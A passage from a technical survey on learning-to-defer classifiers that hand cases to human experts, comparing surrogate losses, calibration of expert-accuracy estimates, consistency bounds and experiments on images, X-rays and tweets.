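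They compared the loss with two-stage training and with a system that learns only to recognise the expert's k classes and defers those images. The table gives system accuracy in per cent for five of the ten experts:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss, w = 0.5 | 90.92 | 91.94 | 93.66 | 97.11 | 99.00 |
| Joint loss, w = 1 | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 96.49 | 97.70 |
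| Two-stage training | 90.47 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 95.50 | 98.05 |
| Recognising the expert's classes | 89.54 | 89.48 | 90.64 | 95.28 | 98.16 |

The paper's headline lead of about one point over two-stage training comes from w = 0.5. The consistent version, w = 1, leads by only about 0.45 points on average over all ten experts and is slightly behind for k = 1, 8 and 9. A lower w suits these ten experts because they are right either always or one time in ten, so it seldom matters much if the system defers when the expert's accuracy is somewhat below the correct break-even point.

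The advantage was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the consistent loss reached 70.12% accuracy and two-stage training reached 62.33%, a gap of 7.79 points (the paper prints 7.89). The two-stage system kept 73% of the test images and labelled 59% of those correctly, while the joint system kept 36% and labelled 72% of those correctly. These figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 70% of the deferred images in both systems, so the gain came from deferring more images. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gain to training one network instead of two. The two-stage classifier may also have been overconfident after memorising a small training set, since it kept so many images that it mislabelled.

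On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the experts were right 94% of the time on the classes they knew. The consistent loss beat two-stage training by about 1.6 points on average when the expert knew between 30 and 90 classes, and otherwise the two methods did about equally well. Here too the joint system deferred more. With an expert who knew 50 classes, it was right on 83.8% of images, compared with 81.9% for the two-stage system, but it consulted the expert on 25% of images rather than 13%. Neither system was trained with a deferral fee. If the fee had been more than about 0.15 errors per consultation, the two-stage system would have had the lower system loss.

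### Tweets, X-rays and real human answers

The joint loss and two-stage training performed almost equally well at labeling 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Mozannar and Sontag simulated three experts whose accuracy could depend on whether a tweet was in African-American English. With the three experts, the joint loss reached 93.4%, 92.9% and 90.4%, and two-stage training reached 93.2%, 92.4% and 90.6%. A system with full knowledge of each expert's accuracy did at most 0.7 points better than the joint loss, so there was little room for improvement. The systems differed in how often they wrongly flagged tweets in each dialect.

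For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag simulated radiologists whose accuracy depended on whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. They compared the highest area under the ROC curve that each method reached at any coverage. This area is the probability that the system ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. When the radiologist was right on every image with a device and 70% of the others, the joint loss beat two-stage training by 0.019 to 0.042 across five findings. When the radiologist was right on 70% of all images, the lead was only 0.003 to 0.010. In another test, they hid the left part of every X-ray from the system but not from the expert. Both methods did worse, but the gap between them remained.

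Almost all of these experts were simulated, and the networks are small by current standards. On the nine tasks with real human answers that Mozannar and colleagues used in 2023, the joint loss with a tuned w did better than two-stage training on two, tied on one and did worse on six. It was ahead by at most 0.4 points and behind by as much as 3.6. In the same study, the joint loss beat two-stage training by 16.4 points on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes.

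The difference between simulated and human experts probably explains part of this. A simulated expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on others gives a deferral rule a lot to exploit. Real people's accuracy tends to vary less between classes. Mozannar and Sontag used crowdworkers' answers to CIFAR-10 photographs, where accuracy ranged only from 90.5% on the hardest class to 97.9% on the easiest.

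## Getting a trustworthy probability that the expert is right

A system can be right to defer an X-ray and still be badly wrong about how likely the radiologist is to misread it. Suppose it defers two X-rays, and its own best answer has a 50% chance of being correct on each. The radiologist has a 60% chance of reading the first correctly and a 97% chance for the second. Deferring is right for both, but the radiologist still has a 40% chance of misreading the first. A hospital that knew this could ask for a second reader or another test.

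Without such a figure, handing over a case can do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical models that read both images and text, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues. In that study, clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. This doesn't prove that a probability would have helped them. But according to *OmniMed-Jev*, regulators and professional bodies now expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty for each case.

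### An estimate that can exceed 1

A classifier trained with Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss also yields an estimate of the expert's accuracy, p/(1 − p), where p is the deferral output. An accuracy can't exceed 1, but this estimate does whenever p is above one half, and nothing in the network prevents that. For example, the estimate is 1.5 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 0.9. The estimated class probabilities, p_k/(1 − p), don't have this problem because they always add up to 1.

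Verma and Nalisnick consider an extreme case with two equally likely classes. The expert is always right, and the input carries no information about the class. The best outputs are then 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferral. The system correctly defers, but most people would expect a deferral output close to 1 here. A network with outputs of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 would make the same decision but imply an impossible expert accuracy of 49.

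The loss is lower for the first set of outputs (2.08 against 4.63), so perfect training would never produce the second. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that real training settles on outputs that give good decisions but don't minimise the loss. The formula also magnifies small errors. For an expert who is right 75% of the time, the best deferral output is about 0.43. If the network gives 0.48 instead, the expert's estimated accuracy rises to 92%.

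### How far off the estimates are

To see how often this happens, Verma and Nalisnick trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The network's estimated probability that the expert was right was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

The obvious fix is to clip these values to 1. Verma and Nalisnick measured the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups cases with similar estimates, takes the gap in each group between the average estimate and the share of cases the expert got right, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. The error was 7.58% for the clipped estimates and 3.01% for estimates from the alternative loss they propose.

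The two softmax figures are slightly inconsistent. If the expert is never right more than 75% of the time, setting 39.4% of the estimates to 1 should by itself produce an error of almost 10%. The figures may come from different training runs. Even so, clipping gives many images an estimated risk of zero, although the expert gets at least a quarter of them wrong.

Using p itself as the estimate avoids values above 1 but works much worse. With an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on three, the calibration error was 37.15% for p, 3.32% for p/(1 − p) and 1.68% for the alternative loss. Theory predicts most of the error for p. The best p is 0.5 when the expert is perfect, so the estimate is 50 points too low on seven images in ten.

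Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier after training by temperature scaling, which divides its scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to apply this to the softmax estimate of expert accuracy, because the estimate has the wrong range for a probability and each output depends on all the scores.

### Separate yes/no outputs

Their alternative is the one-vs-all loss. It keeps the same K + 1 scores but treats each one as the answer to a separate yes/no question. For the X-ray, the questions are whether the patch is pus, whether it is blood, whether it is fluid, and whether the radiologist will be right. With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the loss is

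L(x, y, m) = φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1[m = y] · φ(g_⊥) + 1[m ≠ y] · φ(−g_⊥).

The first two terms raise the score of the true label and lower the scores of the other classes. The last two raise the deferral score if the expert was right and lower it if the expert was wrong. The sigmoid function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(g_⊥) is the estimate of expert accuracy.

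To see why the loss is consistent, fix an input x and average over the labels and expert answers that occur with it. The loss splits into K + 1 separate problems. The one for class k is

η_k · φ(g_k) + (1 − η_k) · φ(−g_k),

which is lowest when σ(g_k) = η_k. The deferral problem has the same form, with a in place of η_k, and is lowest when σ(g_⊥) = a. Because σ is an increasing function, the highest score belongs to the action with the highest probability of being right, and choosing it gives the optimal rule. For the X-ray in the running example, the outputs would be 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The system defers, and the hospital can read the radiologist's 60% directly from the last output.

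The separate outputs also stop training from lowering the true label's score when the expert is right, which can happen with the softmax loss. In the one-vs-all loss, the slope with respect to the true label's score g_y is σ(g_y) − 1, which is always negative, so training raises that score whatever the expert answered.

The drawback is that the class outputs no longer form a single probability distribution. They add up to 1 at the optimum, but not necessarily in a trained network. Montreuil and colleagues point out that several can exceed one half at once, which distorts the comparison with the expert. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 for pus, 0.6 for blood and 0.2 for fluid, and estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 0.65. The system keeps the case because 0.7 is the highest number. But the class outputs add up to 1.5. If they were scaled to add up to 1, pus would have only 0.47 and the system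 would defer.

Verma and Nalisnick accept this limitation and use only the output for the top class as a probability. In the test with the expert who knew seven classes, that output had a calibration error of 6.92%, slightly lower than the 7.92% for softmax but much higher than the 1.68% for the estimate of the expert's accuracy. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers can do poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

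### Skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech

Verma and Nalisnick tested the risk estimates on HAM10000, which has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The "expert" was a second neural network that also received data such as the patient's age and gender, and was right 74% of the time. They compared the distributions of estimated and true error risks using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match the other. The distance was 26.72 for softmax with clipping and 8.02 for one-vs-all. This is a large improvement, but two distributions can match even when the estimates for individual patients are wrong.

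They also compared the accuracy of one-vs-all with that of other methods, including softmax, the alternating method of Okati and colleagues, and a baseline that defers the cases on which the classifier is least confident. The tests used the skin lesions, 10,000 galaxy images and the tweets from the hate-speech task, with a cap on the share of cases that the system could defer. One-vs-all had the lowest error on galaxies and hate speech and was competitive on skin lesions, so its better calibration didn't reduce accuracy. Applying temperature scaling to its deferral output on CIFAR-10 slightly raised system accuracy.

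### Keeping softmax for the classes only

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to symmetric losses rather than to softmax itself. A symmetric loss treats all K + 1 outputs alike, so that deferral is just one more class. But the class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever the class probabilities are.

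Cao and colleagues prove that adding a deferral term to any symmetric, consistent classification loss produces an estimate of expert accuracy with no upper limit. Any bounded version is the same estimate with the values above 1 replaced, as in clipping. Replacing them with 1 still leaves the system overconfident, and choosing a better value would require already knowing the expert's accuracy.

Their solution is the asymmetric softmax. The class estimates come from an ordinary softmax over the K class scores, without the deferral score. The estimate of expert accuracy is

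exp(g_⊥) / (exp(g_⊥) + B),

where B is the sum of exp(g_k) over all classes except the one with the highest score. Since B is positive, the estimate always lies between 0 and 1.

Leaving out the top class keeps the decisions correct. If the top class has score g_top, its estimated probability is exp(g_top) / (exp(g_top) + B). The expert's estimate has the same form and the same B, so the higher score gives the higher probability. In the running example, let the exponentials of the class scores be 5 for pus, 3 for blood and 2 for fluid, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B is then 3 + 2 = 5. An exponential of 7.5 for deferral gives 7.5/12.5 = 0.6, the radiologist's accuracy, and the system defers because 7.5 is more than 5.

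Training minimises the usual cross-entropy for the true label plus a yes/no loss for the expert. Writing q_y for the estimate of the true label's probability and â for the estimate of expert accuracy, the loss is

−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log â − 1[m ≠ y] · log(1 − â).

Cao and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent and that minimizing it recovers both the class probabilities and the expert accuracy. They also show that if the average loss is within ε of its minimum, the system loss and the classifier's error on all cases are each within √(2ε) of their best possible values. The bound on the classifier's error matters when the radiologist is away and the classifier has to answer alone.

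The two parts of the loss are still not independent, because the class scores appear in B. Montreuil and colleagues show that the expert's results therefore affect how the classes are trained. If the patch in the running example is really fluid and the radiologist recognises it, the upward push on the score for "fluid" is 0.64 instead of the 0.8 that ordinary cross-entropy would give. With many experts, these effects can add up.

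### How the three losses compare

Cao and colleagues compared the losses on simulated experts and on tasks with data from real people. The CIFAR-100 experts knew 60 of the 100 classes, with the accuracy shown, and guessed on the rest. All figures are percentages, and the softmax estimates were clipped to 1:

| Task | Calibration error: softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax | System error: softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
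|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | 11.10 | 7.34 | 5.96 | 18.69 | 19.64 | 19.30 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | 18.70 | 6.10 | 5.58 | 24.05 | 22.81 | 22.48 |
| CIFAR-10, crowdworkers | 6.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 8.65 | 9.64 | 8.06 |
| Noisy photographs | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 | 15.08 | 14.17 | 12.59 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 10.33 | 10.10 | 10.06 |

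In the first row, softmax has the lowest system error and the worst calibration, so a low system error doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Softmax also deferred far more often, keeping 40% of the images while the asymmetric softmax kept 85%. If each deferral added a penalty of more than about 0.014 errors, the asymmetric softmax would have had the lower system loss. When Cao and colleagues limited deferral to 10% of these images, the error rose to 59% for softmax, 32% for one-vs-all and 23% for the asymmetric softmax.

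The asymmetric softmax is better calibrated than one-vs-all in every row, but the differences on the crowdworker, hate-speech and chest X-ray tasks are too small to mean much. Its calibration error of 8% on noisy photographs is still large for anyone using the estimate to judge risk.

The case against symmetry is also less clear in practice than in theory. Cao and colleagues tested a symmetric version of one-vs-all, whose estimates can exceed 1 before clipping. Its calibration error was 1.77% on hate speech and 11.68% on the noisy photographs, almost the same as for the asymmetric version. It did much worse on the crowdworker and chest X-ray tasks. Separate yes/no outputs therefore seem to account for part of the improvement, even without a built-in limit on the estimate.

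### When the expert's accuracy changes

A probability estimate that was calibrated during training can become wrong when the expert gets tired. Mou and colleagues gave a deferral network two extra inputs: how far into a session the expert was, and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. They simulated experts on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy over 50 images followed that of real annotators. For one annotator, whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth image, system accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. For another, it rose by only 0.9 points. Most of the improvement came from accounting for how an expert's accuracy typically changes over a session, since withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

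Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

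## Guarantees when the model class is limited

The consistency proofs for the softmax and one-vs-all losses assume that the best outputs can be chosen separately for each input, which requires a model that can represent every function. In a linear model or a network of fixed size, changing the parameters to improve the outputs for one input can worsen them for another. The parameters that minimize the surrogate loss may therefore differ from those that minimize the system loss.

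Ordinary classification has the same problem. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) reports that cross-entropy is consistent over all functions but not over linear models when there are more than two classes. The Crammer-Singer loss, an older alternative, is not consistent over all functions, but it finds an error-free model if the model class contains one. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent only for the chosen model class did significantly better than one consistent over all functions.

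### Realizable consistency

Let H be the set of systems that the model can represent, where each system f consists of a classifier and a deferral rule. Write E_sys(f) for its system loss without a fee and E_sur(f) for its average surrogate loss. The surrogate is realizable-consistent for H if, whenever some system in H has a system loss of zero,

f̂ minimises E_sur over H ⟹ E_sys(f̂) = 0.

The softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag lacks this property. Mozannar and colleagues proved it with an example of four kinds of case, adapted here to X-rays:

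| Kind | Share of cases | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | Pus | Right |
| B | 25% | Blood | Wrong |
| C | 12.5% | Pus | Wrong |
| D | 25% | Fluid | Wrong |

The model has a score for each label and one for deferral. Each score can take any value on one kind of case but stays at zero on all others. The system makes no errors if it raises the deferral score on A, the "blood" score on B, the "pus" score on C and the "fluid" score on D.

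The softmax loss can be made lower by raising the score for "pus" on A instead of C. This is because it penalises a low "pus" score on A even though the system defers there, and A is three times as common as C. The error-free system, which raises the score on C, has a loss of at least 0.93, while the alternative can get arbitrarily close to 0.69. But the alternative has four equal scores on C, and if it picks one of the three labels at random there, it mislabels about 8% of all cases.

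### H-consistency bounds

Realizable consistency gives no guarantee if every system in H makes some errors. An H-consistency bound covers that situation too. It has the form

E_sys(f) − E*_sys(H) + M_sys(H) ≤ Γ( E_sur(f) − E*_sur(H) + M_sur(H) )

for every f in H and every distribution of cases. E*(H) is the lowest loss that any system in H can reach, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. Suppose Γ(t) = √(2t) and both M terms are zero. If training brings the surrogate within 0.02 of its minimum, the system loss is within 0.2 of the best in the class. To guarantee 0.02, training has to come within 0.0002.

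The M terms are called minimizability gaps. Each is the difference between E*(H) and the lowest average loss possible if one could choose a different system from H for every input. The gaps are zero when H contains all functions, so in that case an H-consistency bound implies ordinary consistency.

For a limited class, the surrogate's gap can make the bound much weaker. In the four-kind example, a separate choice for every input would reduce the softmax loss to 0.52, but the best single system reaches only 0.69, a gap of 0.17. For this loss with one expert, the constant given by Montreuil and colleagues makes Γ(t) = 2√t. The bound therefore allows a system loss of up to 0.83 even after perfect training, although an error-free system exists.

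In ordinary classification, the gap vanishes for the usual losses when the model class contains an error-free model, and the bound then implies realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that neither guarantee implies the other once a system can defer. The softmax loss has H-consistency bounds but isn't realizable-consistent, and the reverse holds for the mixture-of-experts loss.

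### Why the error-free pair is hard to find

When a linear classifier that makes no errors on the training cases exists, linear programming can find one efficiently, because each case adds one linear constraint. With deferral, we do not know in advance which cases the classifier has to get right.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that the problem is computationally hard when the classifier and the deferral rule must both be linear. Suppose there are two labels, and some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors. Even then, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, for any fixed ε > 0. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a limited, one-sided chance of error, and few complexity theorists expect it to contain all of NP.

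The proof starts from a 2011 hardness result by Khot and Saket. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a case has label 1 exactly when it lies in both g₁ and g₂, two unknown halfspaces. Khot and Saket showed that it is hard to find two halfspaces that predict such labels even slightly better than chance.

This becomes a deferral problem if we add an expert who always answers 0. The classifier is g₁, and the system defers whenever a case lies outside g₂. The expert's answer of 0 is correct on deferred cases because they are not in both halfspaces. The remaining cases are all in g₂, so the classifier answers them correctly by checking only g₁. Every pair of halfspaces thus corresponds to a deferral system with the same error rate, and a fast method for learning to defer would also solve the halfspace problem.

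This is a worst-case result, so particular datasets may be much easier, but it explains why the earlier losses failed. The softmax and one-vs-all losses are convex, and gradient methods can minimise a convex loss over linear models efficiently. Mozannar and colleagues note that a convex loss that provably worked in this setting would therefore contradict the theorem.

### Solving the linear problem exactly

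One way around the difficulty is to accept a long computation. Mozannar and colleagues write the training problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and restricts some variables to 0 or 1. Each training case i has three variables:

- r_i is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it.
- t_i is 1 if the classifier mislabels the case.
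- φ_i is the classifier's error after allowing for deferral.

The program minimises

Σ_i ( φ_i + r_i · 1[m_i ≠ y_i] ).

The second term is linear because the training data already record whether the expert was wrong. The classifier's error counts only if the system keeps the case, so its term would be the nonlinear product (1 − r_i) · t_i of two unknowns. The program replaces this product with a variable φ_i and two linear constraints, φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0. Minimisation makes φ_i as small as these constraints allow, so φ_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong on a case the system keeps and 0 otherwise.

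More constraints tie these variables to the boundaries. With labels written as −1 and +1, let the classifier answer with the sign of u·x. The constraint

B · t_i ≥ γ − y_i (u·x_i)

has a large constant B and a small positive constant γ. If the classifier is wrong, y_i (u·x_i) is negative and the right side is positive, so t_i has to be 1. Two similar constraints tie r_i to the deferral boundary. Without γ, the solver could set all the weights of a boundary to zero and satisfy the constraints trivially. The formulation therefore assumes that the best boundaries leave a small margin around every training case.

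A program for n cases has 2n variables that must be 0 or 1, so 2,000 for 1,000 X-rays. Commercial solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the running time still grows with the size of the training set, which Mozannar and colleagues call the biggest bottleneck. They recommend the program for small datasets where a linear model is suitable, with careful regularisation against overfitting.

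### A loss that doesn't penalise deferred cases

For larger datasets and for neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss called RealizableSurrogate. With the softmax outputs p_k for the classes and p_⊥ for deferral, it is

L_RS(x, y, m) = −2 log( p_y + 1[m = y] · p_⊥ ).

The softmax loss of 2020 takes the logarithm of each output separately, whereas this one adds the outputs first. If the expert is right, the loss is low whether the system puts its probability on the true label, on deferral or on a mixture of the two. For example, outputs of 0.01 for the true label and 0.98 for deferral give a loss of only 0.02, while the softmax loss penalises them heavily. The classifier therefore does not need to be accurate on the cases it hands over.

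The proof of realizable consistency uses the fact that, with logarithms to base 2, the loss is never smaller than the system loss. When the expert is wrong, this follows as it does for the softmax loss. If the classifier errs on a case that the expert would have got right, the largest output is neither p_y nor p_⊥, so p_y + p_⊥ is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 1.17, which is above the system loss of 1.

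The other fact is that scaling up the scores of an error-free system drives its loss towards zero. Multiplying all the scores by a growing constant leaves the decisions unchanged but concentrates the outputs on the chosen action, which is always correct. The minimum of the loss is then zero, and a system that attains it can't make errors, because its system loss is no higher than this loss. The argument works for any class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying all of a system's scores by a constant gives another system in the class. Linear models and many neural networks qualify.

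The same scaling makes the softmax loss grow without limit, because the true label's output on deferred cases goes to zero. In the four-kind example, the error-free system brings RealizableSurrogate arbitrarily close to zero, while the alternative stays above 0.34.

### Results on synthetic and real data

Mozannar and colleagues tested the mixed-integer program and RealizableSurrogate on data with 30 features and two random flat boundaries, one for classification and one for deferral. On one side of the deferral boundary, the classification boundary determined the label and the expert was wrong 30% of the time. On the other side, the labels were random but the expert was always right. Both methods came close to zero error.

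On error-free synthetic data, RealizableSurrogate reached 97.9% accuracy, one-vs-all and the comparison of confidences both reached 91.8%, and the softmax loss reached 89.1%. The mixture-of-experts loss had the highest accuracy in the paper's table, 99.2%, although the text describes every earlier method as failing. Its result agrees with the theory, since this loss is also realizable-consistent.

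The exact program also helped when no error-free system existed. With 1,000 noisy training cases, its error was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for RealizableSurrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. The best possible error was 7.5%.

These gains mostly disappeared on the nine tasks with real human answers. RealizableSurrogate led on three of them, by at most half a point, and was up to 1.2 points behind the best method on the others. On four tasks, the best method deferred the cases where the classifier was least confident. Probably no classifier and deferral rule in the model class could have produced an error-free system on the real tasks, so the guarantee of realizable consistency did not apply.

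The version in these tests was not realizable-consistent either, because Mozannar and colleagues had mixed in ordinary cross-entropy over the classes. They added it so that the classifier would also learn from deferred cases, which helps complex networks when data is limited.

### One loss with both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is consistent over all functions. They left open whether any loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong answered the question in 2024 by rewriting the system loss. Let κ be the cost of deferring a case, which is 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The loss on that case is

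κ · 1[the system doesn't answer y] + (1 − κ) · 1[the system neither answers y nor defers].

A correct answer costs 0, deferral costs κ, and a wrong answer costs κ + (1 − κ) = 1. They then replace each indicator with a decreasing function Ψ of the softmax outputs:

L_Ψ = κ · Ψ(p_y) + (1 − κ) · Ψ(p_y + p_⊥).

Choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives RealizableSurrogate multiplied by 1/2. Other choices are Ψ(t) = 1 − t, known as the mean absolute error, and Ψ(t) = (1 − t^q)/q for q between 0 and 1, which lies between the other two.

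All of these are realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling. The H-consistency bounds also require the class to be symmetric, meaning each score comes independently from the same family of functions, and complete, meaning a score can take any value on any input. Common linear models and neural networks satisfy both conditions. The bound for the logarithm is Γ(t) = √(2t), which proves that RealizableSurrogate is consistent.

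The X-ray in the running example shows that a loss can have both guarantees and still give poor risk estimates. Of every 100 patients with this X-ray, the radiologist correctly identifies pus in 35 and blood in 25, an accuracy of 0.6. The expected loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.3 for pus, 0.1 for blood, 0.2 for fluid and 0.4 for deferral, so the system correctly defers. But neither the deferral output nor the softmax formula p_⊥/(1 − p_⊥), which gives 0.67, matches the radiologist's accuracy.

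With other costs, such as a fee for each consultation, only the mean absolute error keeps its bound, Γ(t) = (K + 1)t for K classes.

The experiments of Mao and colleagues (2024) show little practical difference between their loss and earlier ones. Their best version beat the best earlier loss by 0.02 points on hate speech, 0.16 on predictions of reoffending and 0.05 on photographs labelled by crowdworkers. Each of these differences is smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

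### Extending the losses to several experts

With J experts, there is a cost κ_j and a deferral output p_⊥j for each one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the loss to

L_Ψ = (Σ_j κ_j + 1 − J) · Ψ(p_y) + Σ_j (1 − κ_j) · Ψ(p_y + p_⊥j).

If two experts are right on the same case, the factor in front of Ψ(p_y) is 1 − 2 = −1. With the logarithm, training could then lower the loss without limit by driving the true label's output to zero much faster than the experts' outputs. The theorem therefore requires Ψ, rescaled if necessary, to approach 1 as its argument goes to zero. This rules out the logarithm but allows every q above 0.

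Mao and colleagues (2025) prove an H-consistency bound only for the mean absolute error, which here equals 1 minus the total probability on correct actions. The bound is linear, Γ(t) = (K + J)t. They also show that square-root bounds, such as those for a single expert, improve towards linear ones when the best action and the next best are rarely close.

In a synthetic test where a linear system could make no errors, Mao and colleagues' losses reached nearly 100% accuracy and two earlier losses did not. On four image datasets with simulated experts, their mean absolute error version beat the better of the earlier losses by only 0.17 to 0.46 percentage points, and they claim no more than comparable performance there. It also deferred far more often on some datasets. On photographs of house numbers, it classified 27% of the images itself, compared with 65% for the runner-up, and was 0.17 points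 more accurate. If each deferral counted as more than about 0.005 errors, the runner-up would do better.

### What the bounds leave out

A correct bound can still be too loose to use. With 100 classes and two experts, the factor K + J is 102. Even if both minimizability gaps are zero, guaranteeing a system loss within one percentage point of the best in the class requires training the surrogate loss to within about 0.0001 of its minimum. In practice, the surrogate's minimizability gap is usually unknown.

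The bounds also don't show that training will get near the minimum. RealizableSurrogate is non-convex, so gradient descent can get stuck. Mozannar and colleagues found that gradient descent still reached zero training error on their linear data, where zero error was possible, but the hardness theorem implies that no efficient method can always do so unless NP = RP.

The mean absolute error corrects the model very little when the model is most wrong. Let S be the total output on correct actions. Montreuil and colleagues show that the total upward push on the scores of those actions is S(1 − S), which is never more than 1/4 and goes to zero as S does. If only one action is correct and its output is 0.01, the push is about 0.01, whereas cross-entropy would give 0.99.

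Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, had already seen the effect in ordinary classification, where training with the mean absolute error converged much more slowly and gave substantially lower test accuracy. They proposed the losses with q between 0 and 1 as a compromise. At q = 0.7, the push in the example above is about 0.04. However, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, describe the existing versions of these losses as non-convex and prone to underfitting on complex datasets.

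In deferral, the weak push can leave the classifier with poor accuracy. Montreuil and colleagues trained the mean absolute error version on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped. The classifier ended at about 11% accuracy, close to guessing among ten classes, and the whole system's accuracy was 70.3% in all three cases. An ordinary classifier trained alone reached 91%. When the task was predicting forest types, the system deferred every case.

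Montreuil and colleagues were promoting a competing loss. Mao and colleagues had reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with the loss that collapsed, using two experts who knew different classes, so the collapse depends on the experts and the training set-up. The bound includes the number of experts but nothing else about them or the set-up. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that other consistent losses can also underfit when there are several experts.

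## Deferral fees, underfitting and training the rule on a fixed model

Like adding experts, a deferral fee can make a consistent loss underfit, meaning that the model does badly even on its own training data. This can happen with a single expert. Most of the experiments described so far left the fee out of training. When Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues included one in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), the classifier got worse as the fee rose.

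### How a fee flattens the classifier's outputs

The softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag weights each action by the cost of the worst action minus that action's cost. With a fee c, deferring costs c if the expert is right and 1 + c if the expert is wrong. When the expert is wrong, deferral is the worst action, so the true label gets a weight of 1 + c, every wrong label gets c, and deferral gets 0.

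Suppose there are 100 classes and the fee is 0.1. The true label has a weight of 1.1, and the 99 wrong labels have a weight of 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights, with 0.1 for the true label and about 0.009 for each of the others. This is true even when the label is clear from the image, in which case the best output for the true label would be 1 without a fee.

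Engineers sometimes use label smoothing, which spreads a little weight over all the labels, to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Here the loss spreads 10 of its 11 units of weight evenly, far more than anyone would choose. The problem also grows with the number of classes. At a fee of only 0.01, the best output for the true label is 0.98 with three classes, so a hospital classifier choosing between pus, blood and fluid would be almost unaffected, but it falls to 0.5 with 100 classes and 0.09 with 1,000.

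The extra weights are there for a reason. Averaged over the labels and expert answers that occur with x, the weight is η_k(x) + c(1 − a(x)) for class k and (1 − c)a(x) for deferral. Deferral has the largest weight when

(1 − c)a(x) ≥ max_k η_k(x) + c(1 − a(x)),

which simplifies to the optimal rule, a(x) − c ≥ max_k η_k(x). The loss is therefore still consistent. But the outputs have to add up to 1, so the gap between any two classes shrinks by a factor of 1 + (1 − c)a(x) + Kc(1 − a(x)). For the X-ray in the running example, with a fee of 0.15, the best outputs for pus and blood differ by 0.12. If the task had 100 classes and these probabilities stayed the same, they would differ by 0.03. A network that learns from a limited number of cases can easily get such a close comparison wrong.

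Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, with an eight-layer network as the classifier and a 32-layer network as the expert. As they raised the fee from 0 to 1, the classifier's accuracy on the training images fell substantially and its outputs became more uniform. They had simplified the loss by using the same maximum cost for every case, which smooths the labels on all of them. The original loss uses each case's own highest cost, so it smooths the labels only where the expert is wrong. This smoothing is milder, but it affects the cases where the system most needs a good classifier.

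The one-vs-all loss has the same weakness. When Narasimhan and colleagues extended it to include a fee c, the best output for class k became (η_k + c)/(1 + c). At a fee of 0.1, the best output for a label that is certainly wrong is about 0.09 instead of 0, and the classifier again underfitted.

### Two ways to repair joint training

The optimal rule compares two probabilities that don't depend on the fee, so the simplest fix is to train without a fee and subtract it afterwards. Narasimhan and colleagues train one network with an ordinary softmax over the K classes and a separate yes/no output for whether the expert is right. The system defers when the estimated expert accuracy minus the fee is at least the top class probability. In the running example, the X-ray goes to the radiologist at any fee up to 0.1 and stays with the classifier at higher fees, without retraining.

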